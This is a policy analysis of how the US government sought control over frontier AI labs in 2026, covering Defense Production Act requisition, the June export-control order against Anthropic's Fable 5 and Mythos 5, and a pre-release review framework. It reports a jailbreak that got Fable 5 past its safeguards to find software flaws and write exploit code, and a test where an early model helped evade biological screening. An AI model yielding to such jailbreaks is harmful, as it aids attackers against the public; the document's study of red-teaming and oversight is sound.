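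The lab's right to compensation is less certain, and two cases arising from the First World War had different outcomes. In one, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate. A customer with a valuable contract to buy some of it got no compensation, because the government had prevented the contract from being performed but had not taken it over (*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, 1923). In the other, the government requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls and cut off water that a paper mill had a right to draw from the company's canal. The mill won compensation (*International Paper Co. v. United States*, 1931). A lab with a long lease on particular machines might resemble the paper mill, while one with only a promise of cloud service looks more like the steel customer. Neither lab could expect compensation for falling a few months behind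 its rivals, which might be its largest loss.

The other constitutional limit applies to a president who acts without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Title II of the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to requisition property, was still in force, but the government had not used it and told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

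Later courts have relied heavily on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions and weakest when he acts against its will. A set-aside of chips under Title I would have Congress's authorisation if judges agreed that Title I covers it. A president who sent officials to take over a data center without a statute would be in Truman's position or a worse one, because Congress has let Title II lapse since then.

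One old seizure power survives in the Selective Service laws, which let the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, though computing time is arguably neither. Congress could also pass a new law authorizing seizure, and it can move quickly when frightened. The steel case would not stop a president who had such a law.

### Machines without the people

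Even if the government can get the chips, it still needs people who know how to use them. An official can make a cloud company hand over 100,000 chips but cannot use the act to make researchers stay at work, because Title I's power to compel contracts expressly excludes contracts of employment.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, gives the fullest version of this argument. It sets the law aside and assumes that a determined government will get its way. Frontier training has no known recipe, unlike steelmaking. A lab's success depends on guesses about the settings for a run, judgement about which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, and a few specialists who understand why something failed. Very little of this is written down. The specialists can easily change employers, partly because California does not enforce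 non-compete agreements, and many are rich enough not to need the job.

jhallard imagines what might follow if the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. In this scenario, the new model arrives late because employees have stopped working nights and started documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month. Teams reorganise, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

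The scenario is fiction, so it can only show that its steps are consistent with each other. The essay's best real evidence is Meta, which had chips, money and researchers hired from rivals on enormous pay packages, but in early 2026 had still not regained a place among the leading labs. A government with reluctant staff would probably do worse than Meta did with willing staff. But jhallard assumes that the researchers would be hostile. Most Manhattan Project physicists were not, and researchers who believed that China was about to overtake the United States might volunteer.

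A government may not need a company's researchers if it has the model's weights. Officials could run as many copies as their chips allowed, and a small team could retrain the model for military work. That may be enough if the aim is to find flaws in an enemy's computer networks this month.

The government might not be able to get a model's weights under Title I, though. A lab sells access to its models, so an order for the weights themselves would look like a demand for something new. But Anthropic supplies Claude Gov in a form the company cannot access or switch off, which would help the government's case because it suggests that a frozen copy of a model is already a kind of product. The code and data needed to train a successor are much further from anything a lab sells.

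By jhallard's estimate, a seized model would also fall behind the best closed models within three months, and might fall behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. Seizing the weights would therefore work well for a government with one urgent task but poorly for one that wants to stay at the frontier.

The balance could change as models take over more of the research, which jhallard admits is in tension with the rest of the essay. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but a lab with 15 executives and largely automated research starts to resemble an ordinary defense contractor, so a government might gain by waiting. The weights would also matter more, since a model that could do most of a lab's research would contain much of its know-how. This change has begun, as labs already use their unreleased models to write code and produce training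 data. But nothing public shows that a government could use a captured model to develop its successor without experienced people, so for now the argument from know-how is stronger.

### The reading for requisitioned compute

The United States narrowly scores 1 for *requisitioned compute* in December 2026. Hegseth threatened to use the act against a frontier lab, probably under Title I, which the government would also use to order chips. But it was doubtful whether the act covered his demand for a model on different terms, and he never asked for chips. On a strict reading that counts only threats to requisition computing itself, the score would be 0.

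The administration has invoked the act for minerals, natural gas and the electric grid, and in June 2026 for munitions, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. No order that requisitions or allocates a company's AI computing is publicly known. But agencies do not usually announce the ratings on ordinary defense contracts, so the Pentagon may already have used one to get chips or cloud time sooner. If such a rating displaced another customer's work, the score would be 3. Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts after 11 December unless Congress extends the act again.

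## Export controls on model weights and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, four months after the threat of the Defense Production Act had failed to persuade the company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not expire, and it applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government. But Congress wrote it with goods, software and technical know-how in mind, and it is still unclear how far it covers a model that customers use over the internet.

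### When does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. A company has to work out whether it is exporting something, and then whether that export needs a licence. Most exports don't need one. An export needs a licence if BIS's control list covers the item for that destination, or if BIS restricts the buyer or the intended use.

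Sending model weights to a data center in another country is an export in the everyday sense, but the law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Foreign persons are people who are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents, and firms incorporated abroad. If a lab in San Francisco gives a French engineer a copy of controlled technology, the law therefore treats this as an export to France.

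Weights fit this scheme fairly well. Whoever has them has nearly the whole model, so giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a release of technology. Remote use is different, because the customer sends a prompt, gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which the law firm takes as a sign that BIS does not already have it. (That is suggestive at most, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already claims.)

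The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign lab copy some of the technology from Claude's answers alone. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unlikely to work because the rules already deal with a similar case. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

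| What happens | Usual reading before June 2026 | Under the order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A lab sends weights to a data center abroad | An export | Needs a licence |
| A lab in California gives weights to a foreign engineer | Probably a deemed export | Needs a licence |
| A customer abroad sends prompts to the model | Not an export | Needs a licence |
| A foreign customer in California sends prompts | Not an export | Needs a licence |

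### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control weights with a general rule. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. It also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad using chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

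The rule had wide exceptions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* describes another exception, under which companies headquartered in the United States or a group of allied countries needed no authorisation unless the weights were going to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anthropic could have moved its weights to a data center in London much as before. The rule controlled only weights, so a customer in Paris or São Paulo could have kept sending prompts.

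Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office dated 12 May 2026, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect despite Commerce's promise not to enforce it. It also found that the promise was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. So a month before the order against Anthropic, the United States had a control on model weights that it was not enforcing. The control would have been little use against Anthropic anyway, because it had an exception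 for American companies.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model that is among the best hacking tools in existence. Fable 5 was for the general public, and only its strong safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the model for hacking. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program, could use it.

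Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of press coverage, relays officials' account of the few hours after the government learned of the researchers' report. The officials had the National Security Agency check Amazon's findings and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him this was a "bad decision".

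Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

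On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under export control. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes some sense because officials could pick its users by name. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch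 and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed that month to let the administration screen the first users of its new model, GPT-5.6.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, while a narrow one unlocks very little. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak at issue was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In its view, recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases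 across the industry.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter that called the threat overstated.

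The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude as well as the flaw. Two days after the order, a senior official attributed it to the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Kessler gave a House committee a more formal account (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by calling the White House, he would not confirm or deny the call, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, does such evaluations.

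This is awkward for the government because, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has published nothing to contradict Anthropic's tests. Its best defense is that the models were only three days old on 12 June, and officials could not yet know whether a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. That might justify a short pause in sales, but it is a weaker reason for locking out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom presumably worked on the safeguards.

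The dispute was hard to settle partly because there is no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they need, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion.

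### The terms of release

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments Anthropic made in return for the release: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the detailed terms are secret. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter provides no criteria for this, no hearing and no appeal.

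Anthropic's own announcement is more concrete. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised officials early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The government therefore obtained some of a frontier lab's computing without using the Defense Production Act, although the amount is not public and the computing is not for training models.

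Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Approve" is a strange word because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing of AI models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the administration had in effect imposed the mandatory clearance that the order had ruled out.

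### Egan's questions

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, raised the main legal questions on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, he asked what authority Commerce was using, why the order was so broad, and why it applied only to Anthropic.

Egan guessed correctly that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS often sends these letters to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, and sent some to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Egan expected the legal ground to be weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia,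 and on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation is about a few hostile countries, but the order also bars Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services would want a model this good at hacking, but knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

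Kessler testified to the committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. He may be right about letters under the regulation, but the members had asked how Commerce could skip the steps that the act sets out for emerging technology, and he did not explain that.

Egan called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that it covered foreigners living in the United States. The government has not publicly explained why sending a prompt should count as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, whose work on the Defense Production Act appears above, has suggested a possible rationale: a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. This might cover an answer containing working code for a cyberweapon. But it would support a much narrower order than Lutnick's, which covered the models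 themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

Egan also reported speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to other labs' models with similar abilities. No such order against OpenAI is publicly known, but OpenAI accepted a restricted launch that same month, so officials were clearly worried about more than one company. Most likely, the hacking risk was a real concern, and officials had little patience left for Amodei after the events of February.

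He asked Commerce to publish what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models shared it. Commerce lifted the controls without publishing any of this. The closest thing to a general policy is another remark by Kessler, who warned at the same hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer stays out of the voluntary process. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, of the Pentagon, made a similar point in October.

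Legion's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on these questions, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which made most of its requests moot. A power of doubtful legality can still be effective when the target has 90 minutes to decide whether to comply and faces criminal charges for refusing.

### What allies lost

The order made no exception for allies. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) notes that it came just before a meeting of the G7 countries. Within days, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported new interest in home-grown AI in Canada and the European Union. Official responses seem to have been cautious. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog and so not an ideal source, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is worried about the concentration of AI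 in a few hands, and it found no formal response from the EU.

The fullest study of the consequences is the August 2026 paper by Woodward and Rogoyski. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost both models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to American frontier models is a privilege that Washington can withdraw in days, even from allies. This matters most for cyber defense, because attackers already use such models. The danger is more in the future than the present, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, that a country can fix without frontier AI.

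How much an ally would lose depends on what it could use instead. The obvious fallback is an open-weight model, because no government can recall a file others have already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of one of the strongest, China's Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would not get quite the same performance.

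On these figures, an ally that lost its American models could still find and fix many of its own weaknesses, though it would be well behind an attacker with the best models. It would also depend on Chinese developers for its next model, which Woodward and Rogoyski think exposes this fallback to political pressure.

They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models domestically, pool resources with their neighbours and keep improving basic security. A guarantee from a lab alone would not have protected them in June, because the order overrode Anthropic's obligations to its customers, so the guarantee would have to come from the US government. An ally that held its own copy of the weights would be safer still, in much the same position as the Pentagon with Claude Gov.

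### A power to switch off

With the order, officials gained the power to make a lab withdraw a product and, for four days, to choose which organisations could have Mythos 5 back. The order did not give the government a copy of either model or any say in how Anthropic trains its next one. It also did not force Anthropic to stop its own research, because American employees could lawfully keep using both models inside the company.

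Lutnick's letter applied only to foreign users, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A lab that had checked its customers' nationality in advance could have kept selling to Americans. The next order of this kind might therefore do less damage in the United States, which would make it easier for officials to issue.

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the quick reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one model while others of similar ability stay on sale. The objection is sound if the aim was to keep a hacking tool from foreigners, since Commerce cannot withdraw a Chinese model, but it is less convincing if the aim was to make Anthropic cooperate. The company gave officials early access, staff and computing time, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Commerce got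 more cooperation with its letter in under three weeks than the Pentagon had in four months of threats.

As of December 2026, no standing American rule controls model weights or remote use of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for weights on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The replacement rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those the frontier labs use. Because it controls where the chips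 go, it does not depend on the theory that remote use is an export. The regulation that Lutnick invoked in June remains in force, and Commerce could send another letter under it at any time.

From 12 to 30 June 2026, the United States scored 3 on the six-step scale for *control of weights* because a single order restricted whom Anthropic could give its two newest models to. No such order is publicly known to be in force now, so the December score returns to 2, the level it had already reached because of the Pentagon's frozen copy of Claude Gov. As written, the Diffusion Rule would have scored 4 from January 2025 until last month, but BIS never enforced it.

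## Government review of models before release

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two models away from customers who already depended on them. Reviewing models before launch gives a government a better chance of avoiding that, and the White House had been working on a system for such reviews since the spring.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which normally takes scarce specialists. When exploits are easy to write, attackers benefit most at first because they need only one serious flaw that defenders missed. Defenders can use the same skill if they get it early, so Anthropic gave the model to its partners in Project Glasswing.

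In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting security flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Officials therefore had good reason to worry, mainly about attacks becoming easier to carry out.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links the White House's change of policy to Anthropic's Mythos model. On his first day in office, President Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his staff were preparing to act as gatekeepers for the strongest models. Anthropic had made its own decision to hold Mythos back, and no rule required the next lab with a similar model to be as careful.

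### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but dropped the signing, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

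Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, full text in the Federal Register) covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system of review.

The system starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was a mediocre hacker would not be covered. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for labs to train for it and for foreign governments to learn what the NSA considers dangerous, but it also means a lab cannot work out for itself whether its next model will be covered.

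Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the labs cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though most of the system is voluntary. This is clearly true for models on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the NSA needs a lab's help to test an unreleased model, and the order lets the lab decide whether to volunteer.

A lab that does come forward can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the press coverage wrongly describes this as 30 days before public release. If a lab plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, but the public might not get it until November or later, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before its public release.

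The government also helps choose which partners get early access. The stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order aims to get such models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A bank that gets the model a month early can fix flaws in its own systems before criminals can use the same model to find them. It also gets a commercially valuable head start on its competitors.

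The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This clause does not stop officials from requiring a licence under another law, as Commerce did with export controls. A lab could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

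Commerce claimed statutory authority for its order against Anthropic and lifted the order after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it. A writer for Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt. The writer may be right about the law but was too optimistic about how quickly the courts would act.

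### GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a review before the new system was ready. In late June, five weeks before the deadline, the administration asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, whose heads have only a consulting role in setting up the order's system.

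On 26 June OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Only Altman's description implies that the government could refuse a company access.

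Officials had some reason for caution in June. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. It found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy. Even so, its skills were similar to those of Mythos Preview, which had been kept from the public in April as too dangerous.

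CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light". The company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited preview began.

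In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that no government permission to release models "is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That seems right as a statement of law, since no order to OpenAI is publicly known. But the request changed what OpenAI did. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch and called the limited preview "bad news". OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. This suggests that OpenAI, which had seen Commerce shut down Fable 5 two weeks earlier, expected a longer delay if it refused.

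### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to read it. An official said the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Companies reviewed the text at a White House meeting on 4 August and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

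The known details of the framework come from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited access and a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to release rather than early ones.

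The storage rule does not specify whether officials receive the weights or only log in to a model on the lab's own machines. Even if the government received a copy, it could use it only temporarily, because the order makes access subject to protections for the lab's intellectual property.

The preference for reviewing nearly finished versions lets officials see what customers would get, including the safeguards. But by then the lab has probably told customers when to expect the model, and a serious flaw is harder to fix.

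The framework also exempts open models. This is partly realistic, because nobody can recall them after release. But the exemption also applies before release, when a review could still make a difference, so a lab could avoid review by making its weights public. Few American labs would do this for now, because they make their money by selling access to closed models. The exemption will matter more if open models catch up with the best closed ones at hacking.

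The framework's secrecy is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting. A smaller lab doesn't know whether the framework covers its next model, how to become a trusted partner, or whether its larger rivals already are. According to Axios's sources, many such companies will probably fall outside the framework, but the companies would have no way to confirm this.

### The autumn launches

There is little public information about how the framework works in practice. The clearest case is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September and released only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google was voluntarily giving the American government early access and planned to gather testers' feedback before a wider release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers independent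 outside testing and a program for trusted users.

| Model | What happened | Known outside review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | System card dated 3 September | Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI decided in September not to release it | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted experts only, from 30 September | Early access for the US government; independent testers |
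| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Launched 9 November, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Public launch 17 November | SecureBio |

It is unclear whether American officials reviewed Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. They probably saw Anthropic's models, because the company had promised in June to give them early access in return for the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programs. In June Lutnick had chosen the first users of Mythos 5 by listing them in a letter, but by November the company appeared to be choosing users again.

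The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what outside testers can do in less than 30 days. SecureBio, a biosecurity group with no government powers, received the model on 26 October, 22 days before launch. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. The order's hacking benchmark does not test biology, so it would not have revealed this problem.

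OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a British government institute's tests of how well the model follows its developers' intentions and how easily people can monitor it. The tests gave British officials information about an American model, but there is no sign that OpenAI needed their consent to launch it.

Frequent releases will strain any review. OpenAI produced three versions of Astra in about eleven weeks. If officials spent the full 30 days on each, they would be testing OpenAI's models for most of the autumn, with several other labs also waiting.

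### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's measures together amount to a licensing system, although no single one is a licence. He thinks they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The threat behind them is the order against Anthropic. In his view, when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests, a program is voluntary in name only. OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and he treats that as evidence that the threat worked.

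He worries most about what a president could do with this power in secret. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model and let a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. He does not claim that either has happened.

Conner doesn't object to government review itself. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the president temporary power to restrict a model. He wants that power to come from a statute, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

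The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with the Center for American Progress, also calls the system licensing in disguise. It considers the informal version worse than a formal licence because companies cannot trace or dispute the decisions. An AI executive speaking anonymously to Politico called the system "a de facto European-style licensing regime" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). The comparison is loose, since European law puts duties on the developers of large models but does not make them wait for approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says only that the order's review periods and partner lists could become something companies feel they have to comply with.

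However, the order binds no company, and the White House says that the companies decide. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reads the order as proof that the administration still has little appetite for regulating AI. That is a fair reading, but the same administration restricted two labs' newest models in the same month. The events of June also support Conner's argument less well than he suggests. Commerce acted against Anthropic, which had not refused a review before launch, because of a flaw in a model already on sale and the company's response to it.

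A licence matters most when a company wants to release a model and the authority objects. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision shows only that a lab can hold back its own model, so it is weak evidence for or against the view that government review amounts to licensing. The best test would be a lab launching a model over officials' objections, but no lab is publicly known to have tried this since the framework took effect.

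Conner's description fits June and July well. Anthropic could not bring back Fable 5 without Lutnick's consent, and OpenAI waited for a signal it treated as permission. The fit is less clear for the autumn, when labs may have shared their models and then launched them on the dates they had planned all along. The secrecy Conner complains about also makes his claim hard to check.

### The September accord

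On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where they signed an accord pledging to police the risks of their own AI systems. Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among those present. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot compel a company to keep its promise.

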